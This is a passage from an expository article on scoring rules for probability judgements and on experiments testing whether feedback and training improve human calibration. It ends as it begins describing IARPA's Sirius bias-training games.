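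Lowering confidence helps only people who are overconfident. It would hurt Paul, the perfectly calibrated player invented by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Paul's Brier score is about 0.167. Baruch, who knew as many answers, scores about 0.209, slightly worse than the 0.202 he would have got by saying 72% every time. His confidence contains some information, but his poor calibration raises his score by more than that information lowers it. On the logarithmic rule his penalty is infinite, because he called 20 answers certain and got four wrong.

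In a game where players choose an answer and then say how sure they are, the uncertainty term depends on the share of answers they get right. MacKay describes this term as unavoidable, which is right for someone forecasting rain, since nobody can change how often it rains, but players can change it by learning more. If Nora studied geography until she got 80% right, her uncertainty term would fall from 0.2275 to 0.16. Easier questions would have the same effect. A Brier score can therefore improve a good deal without any change in calibration or discrimination, and scores from games with different questions are not comparable.

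### The Credence Calibration Game's points

*The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR* uses a logarithmic rule, rescaled so that a guess at 50% earns nothing. If *q* is the probability the player gave to the true answer, she gets 100 × (1 + log₂ *q*) points. The last row of the table shows the average for someone who is right 70% of the time:

| Stated confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
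|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if right | 0 | 26 | 49 | 68 | 85 | 99 |
| Points if wrong | 0 | −32 | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Average if right 70% of the time | 0 | 9 | 12 | 8 | −10 | −100 |

The points measure information in hundredths of a bit, where one bit is the amount someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss. If a friend thinks two answers are equally likely and then adopts the player's probabilities, the points measure how far the friend has moved towards or away from the truth.

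At 90% confidence, a player must be right about 73% of the time to break even. The typical person Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe, who is right 75% of the time when she says 90%, would average about six points per answer, but she could average about 19 by saying 75%. Nora would lose 365 points over her 100 answers. If she had said 70% and 60% instead, she would have gained 745.

Critch did not want to reward calibration alone, because a player could then be perfectly calibrated by tossing a coin for every answer and saying 50% each time. Under his rule, that player would score zero. He also considered a simpler scheme in which a player gains or loses 10 points at 60%, 20 at 70% and so on. Under that scheme she should always say 99%, for the same reason as under the linear reward.

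He then doubles the losses, so that a player who says 60% gains 10 points or loses 20, and one who says 99% gains 49 or loses 98. Under these points, a player does best by saying 99% whenever she is more than two-thirds sure and 50% otherwise. He calls the best strategy "very slightly dishonest", but it is much more dishonest than that. A player who is 80% sure, for example, earns 12 points on average by saying so and almost 20 by saying 99%. Larger penalties are not enough to make a rule proper, because the penalty also has to grow more steeply as confidence rises.

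A rescaled Brier score would also have worked. In Critch's version, a player who says 90% gains 2,400 points if right and loses 5,600 if wrong. He preferred the logarithm because its points have a meaning, and because the Brier version hardly penalizes unjustified certainty. The largest possible loss under the Brier version is only three times the largest possible gain. Under his logarithmic rule, someone who said 99.999% and was wrong would lose about 16 times the largest possible gain.

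He also considered letting players choose between bets and then drawing the winner at random, which is close to how philosophers define degrees of belief. He decided against it because the draw would add more luck to the score, which he suspected would make learning harder.

The questions are hard on purpose. Many players feel they know nothing about sport and want to click 50%. Critch says they can sometimes reach 60% or 70% by using what they know about geography or history, and he wants them to practise that. He also avoids true-or-false questions. Most random statements about the world are false, so a game in which half were true might train players to believe too much. When players have to pick the richer of two rich people, the question includes the fact that both were among the ten richest in the world. Otherwise, a player who recognised only Bill Gates would pick him with too much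 confidence.

### Greenberg's "Practical" rule

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, set out to design a points system that ordinary users would understand. He was building the app Calibrate Your Judgment with the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Muehlhauser (2018) announced the app in December 2018 in *New web app for calibration training*. By June 2024, Open Philanthropy was no longer actively maintaining it.

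Greenberg argues that a scoring rule for a training program needs to be more than proper. His test users expected to gain points when they were right, lose points when they were wrong, and get zero for a pure guess. The usual scoring rules don't meet these expectations. On a two-choice question, one common form of the quadratic rule gives a player points whenever she assigns the right answer more than about a 29% chance, so she can think the wrong answer is more likely and still gain points. Under the Brier and logarithmic penalties, the best possible score is zero and higher scores mean worse answers.

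He also wants players to understand the result within seconds. He speculates that an instant reward may teach people as it teaches animals, but he doesn't test this. He wants to limit both gains and losses so that one huge loss can't make the rest of a player's record irrelevant. Such a loss might also discourage people from giving high confidence even when it is justified.

His solution starts with any proper rule that gives higher scores for better answers. He subtracts the score a random guesser would have received for the same result, then rescales so that the best possible answer earns ten points. The amount subtracted depends on whether the player was right, not on the confidence she stated, so stating her true confidence is still her best strategy. The app applies this method to the logarithmic rule and caps confidence at 99%. On a two-choice question, a player who says 90% gains 8.6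 points if she is right and loses 23.6 if she is wrong. At 99%, she gains 10 or loses 57.3.

These are the Credence Calibration Game's points divided by about ten. The two rules differ when a question has more than two options. With four possible answers, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so in Greenberg's version a player who says 25% scores zero. If she says 60%, she gains about 6.4 points if she is right and loses about 4.6 if she is wrong.

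Because the game caps confidence at 99%, a player who is 99.9% sure can't say so. Greenberg accepts this limitation partly because people find it hard to grasp such small differences, and partly because nobody could practise enough to become calibrated about events that happen once in 1,000 times. Even with the cap, one wrong answer at 99% cancels the points from nearly six right ones, so a player must be right at least 85% of the time at that level to avoid losing points.

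#### Scoring a range

Greenberg uses a scoring rule that is not proper for questions that ask for a range, such as the years between which an event probably happened, although a simple proper rule exists. For ranges meant to be 90% certain, the proper rule subtracts 0.05 points for each year of width, plus one point for each year by which the range misses the truth. If the player moves the upper end one year later, she loses another 0.05 points for the added width, but her penalty for missing falls by one point if the truth lies beyond the new end. The extra year therefore improves her expected score only if there is more than a 5% chance that the truth is later still. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so her best choice is an honest 90% range, with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it and a 5% chance that it lies below.

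For quantities where a guess might be off by a factor of ten or a thousand, such as the number of trees in the United States, the same rule works with logarithms. The score then doesn't depend on whether the question uses miles or inches.

Greenberg dislikes several things about these proper rules. Losses have no limit, and a player who admits ignorance by giving an enormous range is punished severely. She may lose points even when the truth is inside her range, and she gets no credit for having it in the middle.

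His replacement scoring rule gives the most points when the true answer is at the centre of a narrow range, and it caps losses at 57.3 points. A player who gives the range 1900 to 1940 gains about seven points if the answer is 1920, gains about one if it is 1939, and loses about two if it is 1950.

These points are easier to understand, but honest answers no longer earn the most on average. Suppose a player's belief about a date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years. Her honest 90% range is about 66 years wide and earns 4.0 points on average. A range about 88 years wide would earn 4.2, although she is 97% sure that it contains the date. The difference is small, and most people start with ranges that are too narrow, so the incentive to widen them may help at first. But a player who chose her ranges to maximise her points would end up underconfident. Greenberg acknowledges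 that these rules are improper and says he chose them for usability. He tested them on users but reports no experiment on whether they, or the Practical rule, improve calibration.

### Prizes, badges and percentages

The way a designer uses the scores can also discourage honest forecasts, even under a proper rule. For many years, MacKay's mathematics department at York has run prediction tournaments for football's World Cup and European Championship. If only the winner gets a prize, people in second or third place can improve their chances of winning by gambling near the end. Someone who believes a team has a 55% chance might say 100%, because an honest forecast would leave her in second place.

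The leader is tempted to do the opposite and forecast too cautiously. In 2010 MacKay was ahead, with his head of department close behind, and he made his last few forecasts more cautious than he believed they should be. These turned out almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which his rival had been submitting throughout. A badge for passing a certain score creates the same problem, and MacKay advises making any bonus proportional to the score.

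Even changing the scale of a score can reward players for overstating their confidence. Kučinskas and colleagues found that people struggle to interpret Brier scores, so they proposed a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. A player with perfect foresight gets 100%, and one who always says 50% gets 50%. Nora would get 50.5%, barely more than if she had always said 50%. They first claimed that the index was strictly proper, but readers pointed out that it isn't, and they corrected this in March 2026. For a single question, the index is the same as the linear reward, under which players should always claim certainty. The problem nearly disappears over ten or more independent questions. A game could therefore show players the index for their whole record, but should not award it as points after each answer.

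### How people respond to scoring rules

Propriety is a statement about someone who maximises her expected score. Experiments show that real people often do something else.

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, paid 48 Princeton students to forecast the moves of people who had played a simple two-person game in which each player chose Green or Red. They paid a third of the students by a linear rule, a third by a quadratic rule equivalent to the Brier score and a third by a logarithmic rule. All forecasts had to be between 10% and 90%. As theory predicts, the linear rule produced the most extreme forecasts, which were on average 19.4 points away from 50%. These forecasts were also badly calibrated. When students paid by the linear rule gave Green a 90% chance, players chose it only 37% of the time.

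Surprisingly, the two proper rules also produced different forecasts. Forecasts were on average 16.4 percentage points away from 50% under the quadratic rule and 10.2 under the logarithmic rule. Students gave the most extreme allowed forecast 20% of the time under the quadratic rule and 2.5% of the time under the logarithmic rule. Both groups should have reported the same beliefs, so the logarithmic rule's heavier losses probably made people more cautious. Caution was sensible in this task because the moves were nearly unpredictable, but it would be a mistake on questions where people know a lot.

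*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested honesty more directly by asking students for probabilities they had just been told. A student might learn that there was an 80% chance that the experimenters had picked a red urn, and then have to state the chance of red. A version of the Brier score turned her answer and the urn's colour into a chance of winning $8. If she said 80%, she had a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, or 84% overall. If she said 70%, those chances became 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Moving her answer towards 50% therefore lowered her overall chance by only one percentage point, while raising her chance in the blue case by 15 points.

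Many students took that trade. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found an error rate above 40% when people could see how the payments worked, and only 15% of them were truthful throughout. Students who did not see the numbers gave fewer false answers, and their errors had no consistent direction. Another group saw the payments only as feedback at the end of each round. They started out as truthful as the students who saw no numbers, but became less truthful over the rounds until they were as inaccurate as the group that saw everything from the start.

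That last result raises a concern about calibration games, which show players their points after every answer. A player might learn to give less extreme answers to avoid painful losses, and her record would then understate her confidence. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were playing for money and didn't have to assess their own uncertainty. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning also removed the pull towards the middle, so some of that pull came from people misunderstanding the payments. A game could provide the same help by showing the average score for each possible answer, as the last row of the Credence Calibration Game's table does.

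Paying people by such a rule may work no better than simply asking them what they believe. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the lottery version of the Brier score with another incentive scheme and with unpaid answers in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*. According to a summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, participants found the lottery rule harder and slower than simply stating a belief, and made larger errors with it. Being good with numbers did not help them. These studies test how well a rule draws out beliefs people already have, not whether people learn more under one rule than another over weeks of practice.

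There is also no single best rule for measuring how good someone's probabilities are. Douven and Marjieh (2026) used a large set of probability judgements to test which rule best predicted whether people would be right when they turned their probabilities into plain beliefs. Someone with a threshold of 90%, for example, believes only what she considers at least 90% likely. The spherical score, another proper rule, was the best predictor for low thresholds. MacKay notes that it is most sensitive to errors near 50%. A variant of the Brier score that uses third powers was the best predictor for high thresholds. The Brier and logarithmic scores were rarely the best. A designer who knows what the judgements are for might therefore choose a less familiar rule, although the Brier score has the advantage of splitting neatly into parts.

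### How long a record has to be

Under any scoring rule, a short record is weak evidence of how well calibrated a player is. If she is right 90% of the time when she says 90%, the share she gets right after *n* such answers has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*), which is about seven percentage points after 20 answers and three after 100. With 20 answers, she has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right and appearing overconfident by at least ten points. A player who is right only 75% of the time when she says 90% has a 9% chance of getting at least 18 right and appearing well calibrated.

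Paul was 90% confident in only ten of his 100 answers, so the standard error of his accuracy at that level is more than nine points. At that rate, he would need 1,000 questions to reduce it to three points. Average overconfidence is easier to measure because it uses every answer. For someone with Paul's spread of confidence, its standard error is about four points after 100 questions.

Chance also makes well-calibrated players look miscalibrated. The calibration error squares every gap, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Over 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated player who used the same levels as Paul would have a calibration error of about 0.01 on average, half as large as Nora's. Nora's discrimination is uncertain too, because the ten-point gap between her two groups has a standard error of about nine and a half points. In a real record, that gap could easily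 be luck.

Scores are no more reliable. MacKay supposes that every event has a true probability of 50%, and compares someone who knows this with someone who is always ten points off. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of getting the better Brier score after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400. For two people whose forecasts typically differ by ten points, he suggests taking a gap between their scores seriously only if it exceeds 0.02 over 100 questions. He won his department's 2010 tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

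Detecting improvement in one person is harder still, because both the earlier and the later record are noisy. If each contains 100 answers with Paul's spread of confidence, the change in average overconfidence has a standard error of nearly six points. A player whose overconfidence fell from ten points to five could not tell from those two records whether practice had helped her. Averaging over 50 such players cuts the standard error to less than one point, so an experimenter could tell whether practice had helped the group.

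## Experiments on calibration practice

In most of the older experiments on calibration practice, people who saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy became less overconfident. Among the recent studies, one found modest gains, another found none, and in a third people improved on one kind of question and got worse on another. Much of this makes sense if training mainly teaches people to state lower confidence, which helps only those who were already overconfident.

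### Intensive feedback and how much of it lasted

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After every session, each participant spent five to ten minutes with an experimenter going through a graph of her calibration and figures such as her Brier score and overconfidence. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with only three sessions, produced the same pattern. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why the gains carried over to some related tasks but not to others.

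The speed of the improvement suggests that people learned to lower their confidence in general, rather than to sense which particular answers were likely to be wrong. Someone can find out in ten minutes that she is too confident and start giving lower numbers. Learning to sense which answers are doubtful should take longer, so if people had been learning that, the later sessions should have helped more than they did.

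Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), supports this reading. Between three months and a year after the training ended, they compared 15 of the 24 people they had trained with 12 untrained people and eight experts on confidence, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions about which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events happened first.

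| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Share of answers right | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 6 | −3 | −7 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Share of answers called certain | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

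The trained people had clearly retained some benefit. They claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained people, and when they did, they were wrong 4% of the time, compared with 15% for the untrained people. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people were not randomly assigned to the groups, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked only the trained people and the experts to be as well calibrated as possible. Still, evidence about calibration training so long afterwards is unusual.

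Training lowered people's confidence but, as the last row of the table shows, did not make them better at noticing which questions were hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff split the questions into an easy half and a hard half by how far apart the two quantities being compared were, such as the populations of two cities. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. Someone who could sense the difference perfectly would be about 24 points more confident on the easy half. A person with the trained group's average sensitivity would be only about seven points more confident, and the untrained group was no less sensitive.

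Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also estimated how easy a test would have to be for each group to be neither overconfident nor underconfident. The untrained group would have to get about 78% of the answers right, and the trained group about 63%. The trained group got 68% right on this test, close to the 67% they had scored in the last round of their training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group may have been lucky to get a test of about the right difficulty. On a much easier one, they would probably have been badly underconfident.

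The experts had read about overconfidence but had not taken the training. All eight were underconfident, apparently because they were determined to avoid overconfidence. They were more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, which might be a real advantage in self-knowledge. But the two authors, who were above average even among the experts, did not know how they had done it.

Reading about overconfidence does not usually reduce it. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on this research programme, reviews the published attempts to do so. Warnings, clearer instructions and higher stakes did not help, but personal feedback did, as did asking people to give reasons why their answers might be wrong.

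### Feedback on confidence and lessons in the subject

Stone and Opel tested whether feedback on people's confidence and lessons on the subject improve different things. They recruited 84 students who knew little about art history and showed them 100 slides of artworks. For each slide, the students saw two possible periods, such as Medieval and Renaissance, and stated the probability that the work came from the later one. Half of the slides were easy and half were hard, based on how well 50 other students had done on them.

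Stone and Opel then assigned the students to three groups at random. In one group, 29 students received performance feedback. Each of them saw a graph of her own calibration and spent two to five minutes with an experimenter, who advised her not to use extreme numbers without good reason. Another 30 students received environmental feedback, in the form of a half-hour lesson on the features of each period. The other 25 did an unrelated task. All of them then judged 100 new slides. The table shows each group's averages before and after:

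| | Performance feedback | Art-history lesson | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Share right, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
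| Share right, easy slides | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |

On the hard slides, performance feedback reduced overconfidence by about six points more than the unrelated task did. This is a moderate effect, roughly half a standard deviation of the changes in individual students. On the easy slides, the extra reduction was about four points and could have been due to chance. Performance feedback did not improve discrimination on either set.

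The lesson improved discrimination on the hard slides by about one standard deviation more than the unrelated task did. On the easy slides, the lesson had no clear advantage because the students who did the unrelated task also improved, but it made students considerably more overconfident. The students who took the lesson knew they had learned something but had no way to tell how much, so their average confidence rose by about 15 points on both sets of slides, while their accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides and seven on the easy ones.

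Stone and Opel suspect that the lecturer presented the features of each period too much like firm rules, so students who had memorised them expected to get nearly everything right. This could explain why the lesson in European and American handwriting did not have the same effect, since people in that lesson had to work out any rules from samples. The problem was worse in an older study by Oskamp, who gave psychologists and students more and more information about a patient. They became much more confident about him without becoming much more accurate.

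Performance feedback worked mainly by changing which numbers people used. Afterwards, students who had received it rarely said 0% or 100%, and most of their answers lay between 30% and 70%, as the experimenter had advised. Their average confidence fell by about six points on the hard slides and by about four on the easy ones, where they had been only a little overconfident and became slightly underconfident.

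The lesson taught students about art and improved their discrimination, but the experiment does not show that it taught them to recognise their own mistakes. Stone and Opel measured discrimination by how well the students' probabilities separated later works from earlier ones. Suppose a student is always 75% confident in her choice of period and is right 75% of the time. She scores well on this measure because works to which she gives a 75% chance of being late are much more likely to be late than works to which she gives 25%. Yet she is just as confident when she is wrong as when she is right, so her confidence can't be used to tell which of her answers to trust.

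In other experiments, feedback about confidence has mostly left discrimination unchanged. Benson and Önkal asked people for 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. According to Stone and Opel, the forecasts were about football games, and people who received figures on their calibration became better calibrated, mainly because they became less overconfident. People who received figures on their discrimination did not improve on any measure. Sharp and colleagues did find better discrimination after personal feedback in an earlier experiment, but participants could leave questions unanswered, and the analysis left out more than a third of the questions. Stone and Opel think the gain may be an artefact, because people who use more levels of confidence get higher discrimination scores even if they know nothing more about their own accuracy.

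Outcome feedback, which only tells people the right answer, has less consistent effects. It made people less confident in the experiment with five surprisingly hard practice questions, but it increased overconfidence in Stankov and Crawford's vocabulary test. Stone and Opel suggest that its effect depends on whether people discover that they are doing worse or better than they thought. Baranski and Petrusic found that feedback after every answer improved discrimination on difficult perceptual tasks. People make the same kind of judgement repeatedly in such tasks, so they may learn what a wrong answer feels like, which would be much harder with a list of unrelated facts.

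### Three recent studies

The older training took an experimenter's time, which would be expensive to provide for thousands of people. Recent studies have therefore tested apps and online courses.

#### Football forecasts after practice in an app

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports on an American college football forecasting tournament in which 153 business students each made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. Under 30 minutes of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The training was not about football, so the result suggests that practice on general questions can carry over to forecasts. This is plausible because, in three experiments described by Perceptronics, people were about as overconfident about events in the coming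 month as about past facts of similar difficulty.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used coarsened exact matching to analyse the results. This method groups people by their recorded characteristics, treating similar values (such as ages within a few years of each other) as equal. It then compares people with and without the training inside each group, and drops anyone without a counterpart.

Suppose a training course has no effect, but 40 of the 60 trained students follow football closely and only 20 of the 60 untrained students do. If followers are overconfident by 8 points and everyone else by 14, the trained students will be overconfident by 10 points on average and the untrained by 12, so the training will seem to have helped. Comparing followers with followers and the rest with the rest removes this false gain.

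Matching can't balance the groups on characteristics that nobody recorded. If more conscientious students were more likely to complete the harder training, and also took more care over their forecasts, the students who completed it would still look better for reasons unrelated to the training. Random assignment balances both recorded and unrecorded characteristics, apart from chance differences. Matching also limits the result to students who had a counterpart in the other group.

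Luck in the games could also have affected the results. If the students all forecast the same games and favourites lost unusually often that season, students who had become less confident would look better calibrated, whether or not their caution was justified. In 52 games where each favourite has a 70% chance of winning, the share of favourites that win has a standard error of about six percentage points. Adding more students would not reduce this error if they all forecast the same games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their study exploratory and its results a proof of concept, which seems right.

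#### No gain from the Practical rule

*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested Greenberg's Practical scoring rule, the points system designed to be easy to understand. In two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, people chose which of two urban areas had more inhabitants and stated their confidence. One group received no feedback. A second group learned after each answer whether it was right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. A third, the performance-feedback group, also received their Practical score after each answer and, after each block, a measure of how overconfident or underconfident they were overall.

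Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view) were better calibrated overall, but they did not improve more than others from block to block.

This null result is worth taking seriously because the samples were large. If the three groups were of equal size, each had about 200 people in the first experiment and 290 in the second. Comparisons of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second. The experiments would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one Stone and Opel found on hard slides, but they could have missed a very small benefit.

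#### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel studied a longer course sold by Hubbard Decision Research. A writer at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) attended a webinar by the same company and described it as essentially a shortened version of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's earlier training.

The course that Kelly and Mandel tested has six online video modules and six practice tests. It teaches two techniques for adjusting an answer, the equivalent bet and the premortem. In the equivalent bet, the learner imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to her stated confidence. Her confidence is too high if she prefers the wheel and too low if she prefers to bet on her answer. In the premortem, she assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and revises it. For questions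 that ask for a range, the course also tells people to start with an extremely wide one.

The 70 analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave 20 ranges about a week before the course, then answered a similar set typically one day after finishing it. Their ranges improved by 1.17 standard deviations of the individual changes, which is a very large improvement. On the true-or-false questions, they became more underconfident by 0.37 standard deviations. Their accuracy on those questions also fell from 80% to 76%, although this may have been chance. Since they became more underconfident even as their accuracy fell, their average confidence must have fallen by more than four points.

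Stone and Opel's results give some idea of how much the lack of an untrained group could matter in the analysts' case. On hard slides, overconfidence fell by two points among students who did an unrelated task, a quarter of the drop among students who received feedback. The analysts' overconfidence could also have fallen somewhat without training, but this is unlikely to account for a change as large as the one on the ranges.

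### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. But some explanations fit the pattern much better than others.

| Study | Practice | Guidance beyond scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | 3 or 11 sessions of 200 questions | Five to ten minutes with an experimenter after each session | Better calibration, mostly after the first feedback |
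| Stone and Opel | 100 slides | Two to five minutes with an experimenter | Less overconfidence, mainly on hard slides |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Under 30 minutes in an app | No expert facilitator | Modest gains |
| Kelly and Mandel | Three to four hours online | Videos teaching ways to adjust answers | Better on ranges, worse on true-or-false questions |
| Martin and Mandel | Feedback after each answer and each block | A figure for overconfidence or underconfidence | No improvement |

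The length of training does not explain much of the difference in results. A few minutes of feedback were enough to produce a gain in Stone and Opel's experiment, and nearly all of the gain in the 1980 training came after one session. The analysts spent hours on their course and still got worse on one of the two tasks. Short experiments can't show whether months of practice would produce a different kind of learning, and few people have stayed in a training experiment for that long.

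Martin and Mandel point out that earlier successful methods usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. But the analysts had no facilitator either, and their ranges changed more than anything in Stone and Opel's experiment, so a facilitator can't be essential.

Clear advice may matter more. Stone and Opel's experimenter told students to avoid extreme numbers, asked them to repeat the advice, and let them keep their graphs during the second test. The course told analysts to widen their ranges. Martin and Mandel's participants saw that they were overconfident or underconfident, but may have had to work out for themselves how to correct this.

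The points would have helped them very little with that. A player who says 80% when she is right only 70% of the time would gain an average of about 0.4 points per answer under the Practical rule by switching to 70%. But at 70% she gains about five points for each right answer and loses more than seven for each wrong one, so she would need a great many answers to notice the improvement. The summary at the end of each block was more informative, although it was also noisy if the blocks were short.

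Difficulty and starting bias explain more of the conflict, and the hard–easy effect links the two closely. In Stone and Opel's experiment, feedback had its clearest effect on hard slides, where students began 19 points overconfident. The analysts also improved on the task where they were overconfident. Martin and Mandel's participants may have had less overconfidence to correct. According to Stone and Opel, people are neither overconfident nor underconfident when they get about 77% of questions right. In an earlier unpublished experiment by the same researchers, people got about 69% right in each of the true-or-false sets that Kelly and Mandel later used. If the questions in the 2025 experiments were about as hard, people were probably only mildly overconfident.

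Starting bias can explain how much someone improves, but not why the analysts became more underconfident. Analysts who had learned to judge their own knowledge better should have become more confident on the true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel think the course content partly caused the shift. Participants heard several times that they were probably overconfident, saw mostly examples of overconfidence, and were taught to look for reasons they might be wrong, with no equivalent exercise for reasons they might be right.

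### Lower confidence or better self-monitoring

If training only lowers confidence, people should become less overconfident on hard questions but more underconfident on easy ones, and their confidence should be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If training improves self-monitoring (the ability to sense how likely each answer is to be right), people's confidence should fall on questions where they were overconfident and rise on questions where they were underconfident.

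The evidence mostly favours the first possibility. The people Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained were less confident than untrained people but no more sensitive to difficulty. Stone and Opel's students lowered their confidence on easy slides almost as much as on hard ones. The analysts lowered theirs even where it was already too low. The better Brier scores in the football tournament fit this explanation too, because students could have got them just by lowering every number, as Nora could.

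Kelly and Mandel take the lack of a link between improvement on the two tasks as a sign that the course did not strengthen self-monitoring. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a general drop in each analyst's confidence should also have produced a link, between the changes in bias on the two tasks. The correlation between those changes was −0.10. The most likely reason for both results is noise. With 20 true-or-false questions in each test, chance alone gives the change in one analyst's overconfidence a standard error of about 13 points, which could hide either link. The analysts may also have learned two separate lessons, since the advice to start with extremely wide ranges applied to only one of the tasks.

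Another finding suggests that the analysts still had trouble judging their own knowledge after the course. When they were more familiar with a city, their ranges were slightly narrower and slightly less likely to contain its true population, so they may have overestimated how much their familiarity helped. Both relationships were weak.

A course that lowers experts' confidence in general can still be useful if their employer knows that they are overconfident on the questions they face. But, as with raters, correcting the recorded numbers could have much the same effect, and Perceptronics lists this as an option when people cannot be trained. The drop in confidence becomes harmful when the questions get easier or the experts learn more, because people who have learned only to be cautious will stay that way.

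Some methods also reduce overconfidence without telling people about it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people pick an answer and then focus mainly on the evidence for it, so they asked participants to list reasons for and against each answer before choosing. Perceptronics reports that giving reasons against one's answer reduced overconfidence, but acknowledges that repeatedly asking someone why she might be wrong could simply encourage her to state a lower number.

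Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein therefore tried giving people an alternative to weigh without hinting that they should doubt themselves. They showed some people a question with one possible answer, and others the same question with a second possible answer added. The second answer reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. However, asking another group for reasons for and against their answers did not improve performance.

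Asking people to compare their knowledge across questions has not helped either. In another experiment described by Perceptronics, people sorted questions into piles according to how much they knew about them, then sorted them again before giving a probability for each pile. This gave them several chances to notice which questions they found hard. They did no better than people who answered one question at a time.

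#### Errors about one's own memory

Memory experiments test self-monitoring more directly, because researchers can give people a specific misleading clue and see whether they stop relying on it. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) reports four experiments of this kind. Participants studied lists of words, predicted how likely they were to remember each word, and then took a memory test. They did this three times with different words, and some received feedback after each round.

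The experiments targeted several known errors. One is the font size illusion, in which people overestimate how much large print helps them remember words. Another is the stability bias, in which people underestimate how much their memory will change with further study or time.

In the first two experiments, people could compare their prediction for each word with whether they had remembered it. This did not correct any of the errors. In the other two, people also received feedback about the errors themselves. That partly corrected the stability bias in the third experiment, but the fourth did not replicate this result.

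In three of the experiments, font size varied independently of a clue that did predict memory, and the font size illusion shrank over the three rounds. But it shrank in the same way for people who received no feedback. Without that comparison group, the experimenters could easily have credited the feedback with an improvement that came from repeating the task.

These are predictions about future memory, so they may respond differently from confidence in an answer already given. Three rounds is also little practice compared with the eight sessions of perceptual training that carried over to a memory task, and that training did not require participants to unlearn a false belief about what makes something memorable. Still, the memory experiments give reason to doubt that people will stop trusting a misleading clue once they have seen their own errors, or even once someone has told them about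 the clue.

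## Experiments with games that teach people to avoid biases

Calibration games mostly leave players to work out why they were wrong. Another kind of game leads players into a particular error, names it and teaches them a way to avoid it. The largest experiments on such games were part of Sirius, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Players made fewer of the targeted errors, even on tests two or three months later. It is less clear whether their judgement had improved or they had only learned to shift their answers away from the bias, much as calibration training may only lower people's confidence.

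### Sirius and its six biases

IARPA wanted games that would train people to recognise and avoid six biases common in intelligence analysis, and experiments to find out which features of a game made the training effective. *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition* (Gertner, Zaromb and colleagues, 2016) says the programme ran from October 2011 to November 2015 and covered three biases in each of two phases. Several teams built competing games, and *Iterative Design of Serious Games* (2021) says each phase included three rounds of experimental tests.

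| Bias | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Seeking and favouring evidence that fits what one already believes | Searching a missing woman's flat for signs of kidnapping and overlooking signs that she packed |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explaining behaviour by personality and neglecting the situation | Deciding that a curt waitress is rude, when she may be in pain |
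| Bias blind spot | Thinking oneself less biased than other people | Rating one's own choices as fairer than the average player's |
| Anchoring | Giving too much weight to one piece of information, often the first | Overvaluing a house after seeing an inflated asking price |
| Representativeness | Judging how likely something is by how well it fits a type | Expecting a stylish woman to join the smart gym, although most of her neighbours use the cheap one |
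| Projection | Assuming that others share one's own feelings, opinions and traits | Overestimating how many people agree with one's view of public spending |

The first phase covered the first three biases, and the second phase the rest.

### One level of "Missing"

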